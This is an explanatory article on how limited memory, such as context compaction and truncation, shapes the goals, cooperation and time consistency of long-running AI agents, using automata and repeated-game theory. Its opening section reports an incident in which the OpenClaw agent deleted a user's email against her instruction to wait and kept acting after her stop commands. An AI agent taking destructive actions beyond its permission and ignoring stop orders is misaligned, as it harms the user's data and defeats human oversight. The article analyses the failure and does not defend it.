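# How limited memory changes the goals, cooperation and time consistency of long-running AI agents

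## What it means for an agent to have limited memory

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Some agents run for hours or days and produce more text than the model can read at once. The program then has to drop or summarise part of the record, so the agent continues with less information than it once had. Theorists were interested in forgetful decision makers long before such programs existed. In 1953 Harold Kuhn formalised the idea of a player who never forgets, and since the 1980s game theorists have studied players who have few memory states or see only the recent past. Their results bear on which goals a forgetful agent can pursue, when it cooperates with others and whether it keeps to its own plans.

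### The inbox incident of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, had deleted her email against her instructions. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had told it to "check this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting instead. She wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 pm, and by 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands until she reached the Mac mini and killed the processes. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, but the agent itself wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, in a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes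 rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

Yue had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. She wrote that her real inbox was so big that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction when the program replaced older conversation with a summary.

This explanation comes from Yue, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) notes, and she was not certain it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* collected replies in which she said that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's configuration files, but might have missed something. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered that it did and that it had broken the rule. That answer is poor evidence against her account,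 because her question restated the instruction. Her account does not explain as easily why the agent ignored her stop commands. Compaction shortens old messages and these were new, so some other fault must have contributed, perhaps in how the program passed messages to the model while a run of commands was under way.

### Context windows, compaction and truncation

The context window is all the text a language model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the program sends the history again each time, and the history grows with every message and every file the agent opens. According to Anthropic, many of its current models accept a million tokens, but documents use up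 that space quickly. The demonstration agent in *Context engineering* (He, 2026) had to read eight scientific reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. Together they came to about 329,000 tokens, which would overflow a 200,000-token window before the agent had written its comparison. Many programs shorten the history well before it reaches the limit, because models tend to make worse use of a long text than of a short one.

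Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version. Usually a model writes a summary, and the program sends it in place of the messages it covers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the most recent turns word for word, which OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes as that program's normal behaviour. Compaction doesn't distinguish between kinds of text. As He notes, it flattens the user's messages into the summary together with the agent's replies, the tool results and any earlier summary. An instruction in the summarised history therefore survives only if the model includes it in the summary. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the default summary request in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, lists the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The list has no separate item for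 a standing prohibition such as "ask before deleting". A summariser could include the prohibition under the task or the context, but it could also leave it out and still follow the request.

In truncation, the program drops the oldest part of the history and keeps the recent part unchanged, as in chat applications that run on a "first in, first out" basis. Inspect offers a version that by default keeps 80 per cent of the conversation messages, and drops more of the old ones each time the window fills up again. Its manual also classes this as compaction, though the two operations lose different things. The software-engineering agents in *The Complexity Trap* (2025) used a partial form called observation masking, in which the program replaces tool outputs older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder but keeps the agent's own reasoning and actions in full. Such an agent can still see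 that it opened a file fifty steps ago, but not what was in the file.

### Three formal models

Much of the theory uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma as its test case. In this game, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. With a common set of payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two shops are in roughly this position if they could undercut each other every week but would both earn more if neither did. A strategy is a rule that gives the player's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the player may face. For example, tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

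A finite automaton limits memory by limiting the number of internal states. It has a set *Q* of *m* states, a starting state, a rule *f* that picks an action *f*(*q*) in each state *q*, and an update rule *τ* that gives the next state *τ*(*q*, *o*) when the machine observes *o*. Tit for tat needs two states, one for when the other player has just cooperated and one for when the other player has just defected. However long the game has lasted, the automaton retains only its current state, so two histories that lead to the same state have the same effect on its later behavior.

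Bounded recall limits how far back the player can look. A strategy *f* has recall *k* if *f*(*h*) = *f*(*h*′) for any two histories *h* and *h*′ whose last *k* rounds are the same. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) contains a short proof that such a player is a kind of automaton. Its state is the last *k* rounds, and each new round updates the state by adding the new actions and dropping the oldest ones.

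A finite automaton can retain information that a player who remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds would lose. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a player that distinguishes every possible record of the last ten rounds needs at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, states. By round 12, this player no longer remembers round 1. An automaton with only two states can remember one fact from round 1 forever, provided its update rule never overwrites it. The player with the ten-round window can retain that fact only if its own later moves encode it, for instance because it has defected in every round since.

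A decision tree with imperfect recall shows every possible course of events and marks which decision points look alike to the player. Each group of points that look alike is called an information set. If a card player cannot see whether the opponent holds an ace or a king, both cases are in the same information set. The player must use the same rule throughout the set, so a strategy assigns actions to information sets rather than to single points.

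A player may be unable to distinguish the points in an information set because the player never learned the difference, or because the player knew it and forgot. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that separates the two cases. For each point, the test lists in order the information sets the player has passed through and the actions the player has taken. Under perfect recall, all points in an information set have the same sequence. If the sequences differ, the player has forgotten something.

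Tewolde and colleagues use a penalty kick to show that a game with forgetful players may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side would want to depart. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. A shooter with a memory would toss a coin once and stick to the result, so the goalkeeper couldn't predict the side. If the forgetful shooter tosses a coin each time, her choices differ half the time. If she always picks left, her choices match, but the goalkeeper learns to jump left. A written note of the first coin toss would solve this, but the model excludes such notes because, according to Tewolde and colleagues, they amount to a form of memory.

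Absent-mindedness is an extreme case of imperfect recall. Two decision points on the same path fall into one information set, so the player cannot tell whether it has already faced the current decision. The standard example is a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

The tree can also be used to check whether a plan is time consistent, meaning that the agent, reviewing it at any later decision point, finds no better way to continue. A firm's plan fails this test if it threatens a price war to keep a rival out, but sees once the rival has entered that the war would only lose it money. For a single agent with fixed preferences and perfect recall, the best plan passes, at least at the decision points the plan can reach. If the agent forgets, its best plan can fail even though its preferences have not changed.

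Yue's case is different, if her account is right. Her agent lost part of the goal and then pursued the rest, rather than reconsidering the plan to wait for approval and finding a better one.

### Which model fits which agent

An agent that summarises its history behaves much like an automaton. In *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the compacted context and the model's next response become the agent's new internal state, and the agent carries only that state forward. OpenAI similarly describes its own compaction feature as meant to preserve the "state needed for subsequent turns". The closest match is *MemAgent* (2025), a system that reads very long texts in chunks and keeps a memory of fixed length, which starts empty. After each chunk, the model overwrites the memory using only the old memory and the latest chunk. An automaton updates its state in almost exactly the same way. The developers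 trained the system by rewarding good final answers, so the training shapes what the memory keeps, much as a player in the theory chooses an automaton that will do well.

Truncation resembles bounded recall, except that the limit is set in tokens or messages rather than rounds. One long document can push out fifty short exchanges, so the number of past steps the agent can see depends on what it has read recently. A theorem that assumes the agent recalls a fixed number of rounds, *k*, therefore applies only roughly.

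Some agents keep notes in files and restart from them after a reset. A decision tree is the better model for these agents because the modeller can group together the histories that would have left the same notes. Suppose the notes contain only "inbox sorted up to March". An agent restarting from them cannot tell whether the user has approved the deletions or is still considering them, so both histories belong to one information set. If the agent also fails to record that it has restarted, it may encounter the same notes twice in one task and be absent-minded in the technical sense. The tree can represent summarised and truncated histories in the same way, which makes it the most general of the three models, but it does not measure how much memory an agent has.

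### Limits of the comparison

Agents can look up information that is no longer in their context. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes offloading, in which the program moves a tool's output to a file and leaves a pointer in the context. The agent can then recover the exact text, which a summary does not allow. OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk after compaction. A player in the theory who has forgotten round 1 has no archive to consult, so results about such players can overstate what an agent with files must lose. But the archive helps only if something prompts the agent to open it, and an agent that has lost an instruction to wait for approval has no particular reason to look for that instruction.

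The number of states seldom limits a real agent. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine. This has little bearing on practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a summary of only 1,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Remembering one yes-or-no instruction at most doubles the number of states an automaton needs, and Yue's instruction would have fitted into any summary.

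The classical models describe an agent's update rule poorly. They assume that the player settles on the rule in advance and the machine follows it without error. In an agent, a language model writes the summary afresh each time, and may keep an instruction on one run and drop it on the next. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens. Truncation follows predictable rules, and so did the poker programs cited by Tewolde and colleagues, which discarded unimportant details of the past to save computation. Tewolde and colleagues argue that this predictability makes forgetting by design easier to model than human forgetting, but their argument applies much less to summaries.

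Finally, part of the context is usually exempt from compaction. According to Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code keeps the system prompt (the developer's text that precedes the conversation) unchanged and reloads the project's main instruction file from disk. Rules tied to particular files disappear until the agent next reads a matching file. Inspect also preserves system messages and the input that sets the task. The bounded-recall model has no such protected region, and an automaton has one only if its designer builds it into the update rule. For an agent, where a user puts an instruction can therefore matter as much as the size of the memory. Yue typed her instruction into the chat, and the words "this inbox too" suggest that the conversation had already started.

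## Which goals an agent can pursue with a given amount of memory

Some goals need no memory, some need a single bit, and a few need more than any finite machine can hold. Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a way to measure how much memory a strategy needs. After each history that could arise while a player follows the strategy, the strategy gives a complete rule for how the player should continue. The number of different rules across all such histories is the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out the strategy.

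An automaton retains only its current state, so histories that require different continuations must lead to different states. The machine therefore needs at least one state per continuation. That many is enough, because a designer can use the continuations themselves as the states. In each state, the machine takes the action that the continuation prescribes now, then moves to the continuation that remains after the next observation. Tit for tat, for example, has two states, "cooperate now, then copy" and "defect now, then copy".

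### Permissions, budgets and matching counts

For example, an agent that sorts email might be allowed to delete spam only after the user gives permission. Until then, it flags the spam and leaves it in place. At any point, the agent should either keep flagging until permission arrives or delete spam from then on, so two memory states are enough however long the task lasts.

An agent with bounded recall, which sees only the last *k* steps, cannot carry out a goal that requires it to treat spam differently once the user has given permission, however large *k* is. Suppose the user gives permission and then *k* newsletters arrive, which the agent leaves alone. In another history, the user never gives permission and the same *k* newsletters arrive. The last *k* steps are identical, so the agent must treat the next piece of spam the same way in both histories, which is a mistake in one of them.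 A longer window only means that it takes more newsletters to cause the error. A language-model agent has the same problem once truncation removes the user's message from its context.

Yue's instruction to wait for approval is slightly different, because it restricted an agent that had been free to act. It still needs only two states, one for waiting and one for being free to act. "Never restricted" and "approved" can share a state because the agent should act the same way from then on in both cases, including stopping if the user imposes a new restriction.

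Separate permissions multiply the number of states an agent needs. If the user can approve or refuse deletions in each of ten folders, each combination of approvals requires different behavior afterward, so the agent needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. A note with ten yes-or-no entries is enough to record which state it is in.

An agent needs *n* + 1 memory states to enforce a spending limit of *n* dollars, if purchase requests come in whole dollars and it approves every request that fits within the remaining budget. If 30 dollars remain after one history and 20 after another, the agent should approve a 25-dollar request in the first case and refuse it in the second, so the two histories need different states. The same holds for any two different remainders between 0 and *n*. Nothing else about the history matters, so *n* + 1 states are enough. A limit of 1,000 dollars therefore requires 1,001 states,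 which fit into ten bits.

An agent that sees only the last *k* steps would pursue a different goal, because it can apply the spending limit only to purchases made in those steps. It no longer counts older purchases, so it may spend the whole budget again every *k* steps.

No finite automaton can match two counts that have no upper bound. For example, an agent might have to open as many database connections as its user requests and then close exactly as many. Because an automaton has finitely many states, two different numbers of openings must leave it in the same state. It then closes the same number of connections in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. This limit rarely matters in practice, because the memory needed grows very slowly with the count, and twenty bits are enough to count to a million.

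### When the agent can see everything that matters

All these counts assume that the agent cannot observe the relevant fact in its surroundings. If the shop displays the remaining budget at every purchase, the agent needs no memory to stay within its spending limit.

The standard model of a fully visible world is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees the current situation *s* and picks an action *a*, which determine a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and the probabilities of the next situation. Textbooks call the situation a "state", but here that word means the agent's memory. The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ and *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth.

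For this objective the best action depends only on the current situation. The value *V*(*s*) of being in situation *s* satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × expected *V*(next situation) ],

and nothing about the past appears in the equation. Rewards that the agent has already collected stay the same whatever it does next, so two visits to one situation pose the same problem and have the same solution. With finitely many situations and actions, this is also true of an agent that maximises its average reward per step in the long run.

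Other goals need memory even when the agent can see everything. For example, a security robot may have to keep visiting two rooms joined by a corridor forever. If it chooses each move based only on where it is, it makes the same turn every time it is in the corridor and never returns to the other room. One bit of memory is enough, because the robot can remember which room it visited last and go to the other. With *k* places to visit, *k* memory states are enough, one for each place that may come next.

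### When a coin can replace memory

The robot could also toss a coin to choose a room each time it reaches the corridor. It would then visit both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. Main and Randour (2022) give the general version in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*. If a player with finite memory randomises only its actions, and an action has a positive probability at every step, the player will almost surely take that action eventually.

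The robot with the coin visits rooms at irregular intervals. Over ten trips, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never visiting a given room, so it can't guarantee a visit every hour. A coin doesn't help with the permission goal. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission, and deletes spam with probability one half, will break the rule half of the times it lacks permission.

Main and Randour show that a player with finite memory can randomise in its initial memory state, its actions or its memory updates, and the choice affects which behaviours are possible. A player who tosses a fresh coin at every step can produce any sequence made up of two actions, while one who randomises only at the start can produce only finitely many sequences in a predictable environment. But adding a toss at the start allows behaviour that fresh tosses alone can't produce. Suppose that on heads the player takes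 action *a* for ever, and on tails it picks *a* or *b* at random at every step. Seen from the start, *b* has a positive chance of occurring at any given step, yet half the time it never occurs. A player who randomises only actions can't imitate this because it would have to remember the initial toss, which is the same difficulty the forgetful penalty taker has.

Random memory updates are the most powerful of the three. A player who has them, and can see its own actions, can give up either the random start or the random actions without losing any strategy. But in Main and Randour's construction, giving up random actions multiplies the number of memory states by the number of situations and by the number of actions.

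### Rewards that depend on the past

Machine-learning researchers often give an agent its goal by rewarding it, which raises the question of whether the reward must depend on a memory of earlier events. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. They proved this for tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole courses of events. A policy assigns one action to each situation. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set earns the same total and every other policy earns less.

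One example is the task "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the situation is the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others. A smaller example has two situations and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one situation. Two policies are acceptable: action 1 in the first situation and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both situations. An agent that takes action 1 everywhere is then also optimal, even though it fails the task.

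The agent needs no memory to perform either task. For example, it can obey the grid instruction by always moving left. But the designer cannot tell from a position and a single move whether the agent has changed direction. If the description of the situation includes the previous direction, penalizing every change is enough.

Some counterexamples have nothing to do with memory. In another of Abel and colleagues' cases, the good policy and the bad one differ only in a situation that the agent never reaches, so no Markov reward can make one more valuable than the other, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out. This case would matter to few designers. But Abel and colleagues also found tasks without a Markov reward when they drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly all the settings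 they tried, at least some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

One solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of such policies can be characterised by some collection of Markov rewards. In the example with two situations, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2. If the agent meets both situations equally often, the designer can require each action to make up at least half of the total, which excludes the policies that use the same action in both situations.

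Another approach is to give the reward its own memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the events of the task and sets the reward according to its current state. For the email agent, it would have the two states of the permission goal, penalising deletions in "no permission yet" and rewarding them in "permission given". Once the designer counts the machine's state as part of the situation, the reward is Markov again and the usual methods apply. The agent must still either see the machine's state or keep track of it in its own memory.

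### Goals with different discount rates

An agent may need memory to pursue two goals together even if it needs none to pursue either one alone. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an agent that chooses to work or play at each step. Play earns a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, which is low because the pleasure of play is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the discounted totals for work and play with equal weight.

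| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent repeats the calculation at the next step, it gets the same answer and plays again. It puts off work every time and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

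To keep to its plan, the agent has to change the weights as time passes. Judged from the start, a one-step delay multiplies the value of work by 0.9 and the value of play by 0.5. With those weights, starting work now is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. Each goal's weight after *t* steps is its starting weight times its discount factor to the power *t*. After three steps the weights are 0.9³ = 0.729 for work and 0.5³ = 0.125 for play, so work has 0.729/0.854, or about 85 per cent, of the total weight. An agent that forgets how much time has passed goes back to giving work 50 per cent, and its plan reverses.

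Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids this. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is time consistent, and is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good for each of its goals. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the agent's preference between them can depend only on work, so it must discount the future with work's discount factor. If they are equally good for work but not for play, it must use play's. The agent can meet both requirements only if the two discount factors are equal.

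Economists had already found this problem in groups of people. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who maximise the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both dates are a day later, they prefer to wait, by 13.35 to 13. Once that day has passed, they will prefer the 10 again. Jackson and Yariv proved that any method of combining the utilities of people with different discount factors is time inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one person. When they had laboratory subjects make such choices for other people, three quarters showed a bias towards the present and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. According to the journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015),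 voting doesn't solve the problem, because it leads to intransitive decisions unless one person dictates.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this theorem tacitly assumes the group ranks future plans in the same way at every date, which they call time invariance. Without that assumption the group can be consistent, and they derive the same shifting weights as Pitis. The distinction between consistency and invariance explains what goes wrong when the agent forgets. An agent that has lost track of time has to evaluate its future in the same way at every date, so it is time invariant even if its designer didn't want that.

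The agent needs little memory. In Pitis's scheme, it stores one number per goal and updates it at every step. If the discount factors never change, it needs only the starting weights and the elapsed time, and it can calculate the elapsed time from a clock and a recorded starting time. For the plan "play once, then work", one bit is enough to record whether the agent has played yet.

It is less clear that an agent should keep its original weights for ever. Pitis objects that perfect consistency makes the first decision maker a dictator over all later ones, which is hard to defend if preferences change or later generations have to live with the result. He considers letting the weights reset every *N* steps, so that the agent plays once in that time. The first decision maker loses little if *N* is large. Playing once and then working for the next 30 steps is already worth more than working for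 ever, whatever happens afterwards. So an agent that loses its weights occasionally does much better than one that loses them at every step.

Pitis prefers to let old weights fade gradually. In one example, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards a taste for occasional play. An agent that gives the past no weight plays for five steps before it starts to work, and its behaviour is worth 2.635 to the first decision maker. An agent that keeps 90 per cent of the old weighting at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. The first decision maker could get at most 3.200.

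### Weighing evidence with a few states

Agents also use memory to learn which of several possibilities is true. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found how well a machine with *m* states can do this when there are two hypotheses. The machine receives independent observations one at a time, updates its state by a fixed rule, which may involve chance, and guesses a hypothesis from its current state. Let *R* be the largest possible likelihood ratio of an observation divided by the smallest, and let *π*₀ and *π*₁ be the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. Unless the priors are so lopsided that the machine does better to ignore the evidence, the lowest achievable long-run probability of error is

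*P*\* = [2√(*π*₀*π*₁*R*ᵐ⁻¹) − 1] / (*R*ᵐ⁻¹ − 1).

When the hypotheses are equally likely, this simplifies to 1/(1 + *R*^((*m*−1)/2)).

If a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and tails has one of 0.4/0.6, so *R* is 2.25 and the error with *m* states is 1/(1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹). With two states the error is 0.40, which a machine can achieve by storing only the last toss. With five states it is about 0.165, and getting it below 0.01 takes 13 states. A machine with unlimited memory could bring the error arbitrarily close to zero by counting the heads.

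A natural design for five states is a counter that moves up one on heads and down one on tails, and stays put when it reaches an end. If it guesses by which side of the middle it is on, and guesses at random in the middle, it is wrong 27.5 per cent of the time. The best five-state machines spend nearly all their time at the two ends, where the evidence is strongest. When such a machine is at the top and the coin lands tails, it moves down only with some tiny probability. With the 0.6 coin, it is at the top 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, times as often as at the bottom, which gives an error rate of 1/6.06, or 16.5 per cent.

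No machine can do better, because neighbouring states cannot differ much in what they imply about the coin. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes this as the core of the proof. Each state has a ratio between how often the machine is in it under one hypothesis and how often under the other. This ratio can change by a factor of at most *R* from one state to the next, and so by a factor of at most *R*ᵐ⁻¹ across all *m* states.

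Storing the tosses themselves uses memory far less efficiently. A window that holds the last five tosses uses 2⁵ = 32 states, and an agent that guesses by the majority of the five is wrong 31.7 per cent of the time. The best machines with 32 states have an error of about 3.5 in a million, but they need a very large number of tosses to reach it because they change their guess so rarely.

The result changes if the agent has a clock. Berg and colleagues report that three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small if the update rule can depend on the step number. They regard this as an absurd consequence of not counting the memory the clock uses, and leave such machines out of their survey. Leaving the clock out of the memory count is more realistic for an AI agent, because the program running it can add the date and time to its context.

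Randomness also saves memory here, by letting the machine leave an end state very rarely. A machine without randomness has to wait for an unlikely sequence of tosses, such as a long run of tails, and needs extra states to keep track of it. Hellman (1972) proved in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any given pair of hypotheses, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the missing randomness, however large the memory is. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020) showed in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that this number grows without bound as one of the two coins comes closer to always landing heads.

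### Biases that come from using memory well

A machine that rarely leaves its end states can look prejudiced even when it is making the best use of its memory. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) develops this idea for a decision maker who receives signals until a random moment and then has to choose between two actions. Wilson treats the decision maker as a series of players, one for each memory state in each period, who know only which state they are in. The best memory rule is an equilibrium of the game among these players. This rule produces several biases that psychologists have observed in people, including confirmation bias and the polarisation of beliefs. According to the economist Tai-Wei Hu's summary of one of Wilson's findings, the decision maker responds only to extreme signals.

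The five-state machine shows how polarisation can arise. Its states run from 1, which favours the 0.4 coin, to 5, which favours the 0.6 coin. One agent starts in state 2 and another in state 4, and both see tails, heads, heads, tails. The first agent moves to state 1 on the first toss and almost certainly stays there. The second moves to 3, back to 4 and then to 5, where it almost certainly ignores the final tails. The agents now disagree more than before, even though they saw the same evidence and it favours neither coin on balance.

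A language-model agent can show similar stickiness if its summary records a conclusion without the evidence for it. Stickiness alone does not make the summary bad, because even the best possible rule in Wilson's result is sticky. However, a model's summaries may not come close to that rule.

### When more memory adds nothing

In Hellman and Cover's problem, every extra memory state lowers the error. Wilson (2014), in *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"*, proves a similar result for her decision maker, under a condition on the signals and how long they are likely to continue. In both models, the truth stays fixed while the evidence comes in. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, let the truth change. Their example is a firm that decides each period whether to make a product. Each period, demand switches between high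 and low with probability *α*, and the firm receives a signal that is correct with probability *q*.

If *α* is at least *q*(1 − *q*), a firm that remembers only the last signal does as well as one that remembers everything and reasons perfectly. This requires demand to switch in at least 9 per cent of periods if signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and in about 1 per cent if they are right 99 per cent of the time. Even a long run of "high" signals can't make the firm very sure of high demand, because demand may have switched in the meantime. At these switching rates, the firm's confidence before the next signal never exceeds *q*. A single "low" signal then brings it down to one half or less, so the firm should always act on the latest signal.

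Extra states can make the firm's choices worse if it has to use them. When *q* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.1, a firm that follows the last signal makes the right choice in 82 per cent of periods. A firm that uses the three-state counter described above, moving one step per signal and choosing at random in the middle state, is right in only about 81 per cent, because it needs two contrary signals to switch completely from one choice to the other. The counter does better when signals are poor and demand is stable. When *q* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.01, a firm using it is right in about 63 per cent of periods, compared with about 60 per cent for a firm that follows the last signal.

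A third memory state cannot hurt a firm that is free to leave it unused. Monte and Said find that when demand is unstable enough, the best rule for a firm with three states uses only two of them.

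## Cooperation when memory is costly

A spare memory state does no harm if keeping it carries no penalty. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied cooperation when keeping each state carries a small penalty. He found that players who save memory drop the threats that make cooperation safe, so two such players cannot cooperate permanently.

### The model

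Each player chooses a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma forever, so there is no last round to plan for. The payoffs differ from those given earlier. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Players care about their average payoff per round over the whole game, so gains or losses in any finite number of rounds don't matter.

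The machines are Moore machines, the type of finite automaton defined earlier, and their update rule is a "transition function". The table describes three machines, which all start in the state "friendly".

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperation | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Friendly |
| Tit for tat | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
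| | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |

Rubinstein imagines that a player pays a small fee per round for each state in its machine, even states the machine never enters. The player prefers the machine with the higher average payoff, and the fee matters only when the averages are equal, in which case the player chooses the machine with fewer states.

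Without the fee, machines can sustain any repeating sequence of actions that gives each player an average payoff above 0, because each player can threaten to defect forever if the other departs from it. Game theorists call this the folk theorem. Two grim machines are the simplest example. A player who always cooperates with grim averages 2, while one who defects gets 3 once and at most 0 in every later round.

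### How the threat disappears

When two grim machines meet, both cooperate in every round and neither enters its hostile state. The first player can therefore delete that state, leaving a machine that always cooperates and still averages 2 against grim. The player prefers this machine because it earns the same payoff with one state instead of two, so two grim machines are not an equilibrium.

The second player now faces a machine that cooperates whatever happens, and can average 3 by always defecting. That leaves the first player with an average of −1, so the first player does better by defecting too. The process stops once both players always defect, because nobody can average more than 0 against a constant defector and neither machine has a state it could drop. Two tit-for-tat machines fail for the same reason as two grim machines. Rubinstein compares the lost threat to institutions and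 human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

A threat can survive if its states also have another use. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2018), a later survey, describes two machines that take turns cooperating. Each defects in its "take" state and moves to "give" only after the other player cooperates. In "give", it cooperates once and then returns to "take". If one machine starts in "take" and the other in "give", each gets 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, for an average of 1. If a player refuses to give, the other machine stays in "take" and keeps defecting. This punishment needs no extra state because the machine already uses "take" every second round.

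### Why permanent cooperation cannot be a solution

In the 1986 paper, a pair of machines is a solution only if, at every stage of the game, neither player could switch to a machine that earns more or to a smaller one that earns the same. The machines in a solution therefore contain only states that they use infinitely often.

Any two finite machines playing each other eventually repeat a cycle of states. Rubinstein proved that in a solution neither machine enters the same state twice within one cycle. Suppose player 1's machine entered a state twice. Player 2 could then make it repeat only the part of the cycle between the two visits, or only the rest. If one part gave player 2 a higher average payoff than the other, player 2 would do better by repeating that part than by completing the full cycle. If the averages were equal, player 2 could repeat just one part with a smaller machine.

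He also proved that both players change their actions at the same time. If player 1 switches from defecting to cooperating while player 2 cooperates in both rounds, player 2 is using two states only to count the rounds. One state would be enough, because player 1's switch already shows when to move on.

It follows that a cycle cannot combine mutual cooperation with rounds where only one player defects. Permanent mutual cooperation fails because each player could produce it with a single state, and a machine with one state cannot punish. A cycle that mixes mutual cooperation with mutual defection also fails. The machines have no states outside the cycle, so a machine can punish only by jumping to another point in it. A player's prospects are worst at the end of a run of cooperation, when the defections are about to start. A player who defects in the last round of that run gets 3 instead of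 2, and the other machine has no worse point to jump to.

Two kinds of solution remain. Either both players always defect, or they take turns being the only one to defect, each in more than a quarter but less than three quarters of the rounds. If they split the turns evenly, each player averages 1 per round, half of what each would get if both always cooperated.

### Choosing a machine once

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) uses ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which the players compare machines only before play begins. A state is therefore worth keeping even if the machine needs it only once.

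The 2018 survey gives the example of a machine with two states. It starts in "show off", where it defects, and moves to "cooperative" only if the other player defects too. It then cooperates until the other player defects, which sends it back to "show off". Two such machines defect in the first round and cooperate in every later round, so each averages 2. A player who deletes "show off" always cooperates and averages −1, because the other machine stays in "show off" and keeps defecting. A player who always defects gets 0 and 3 in turn, for an average of 1.5. No machine of any size averages more than 2 against this machine.

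This pair is not a solution in the 1986 sense, because each player would delete the "show off" state after the first round, when it is no longer needed. Whether costly memory destroys cooperation therefore depends on whether players can simplify their machines during play.

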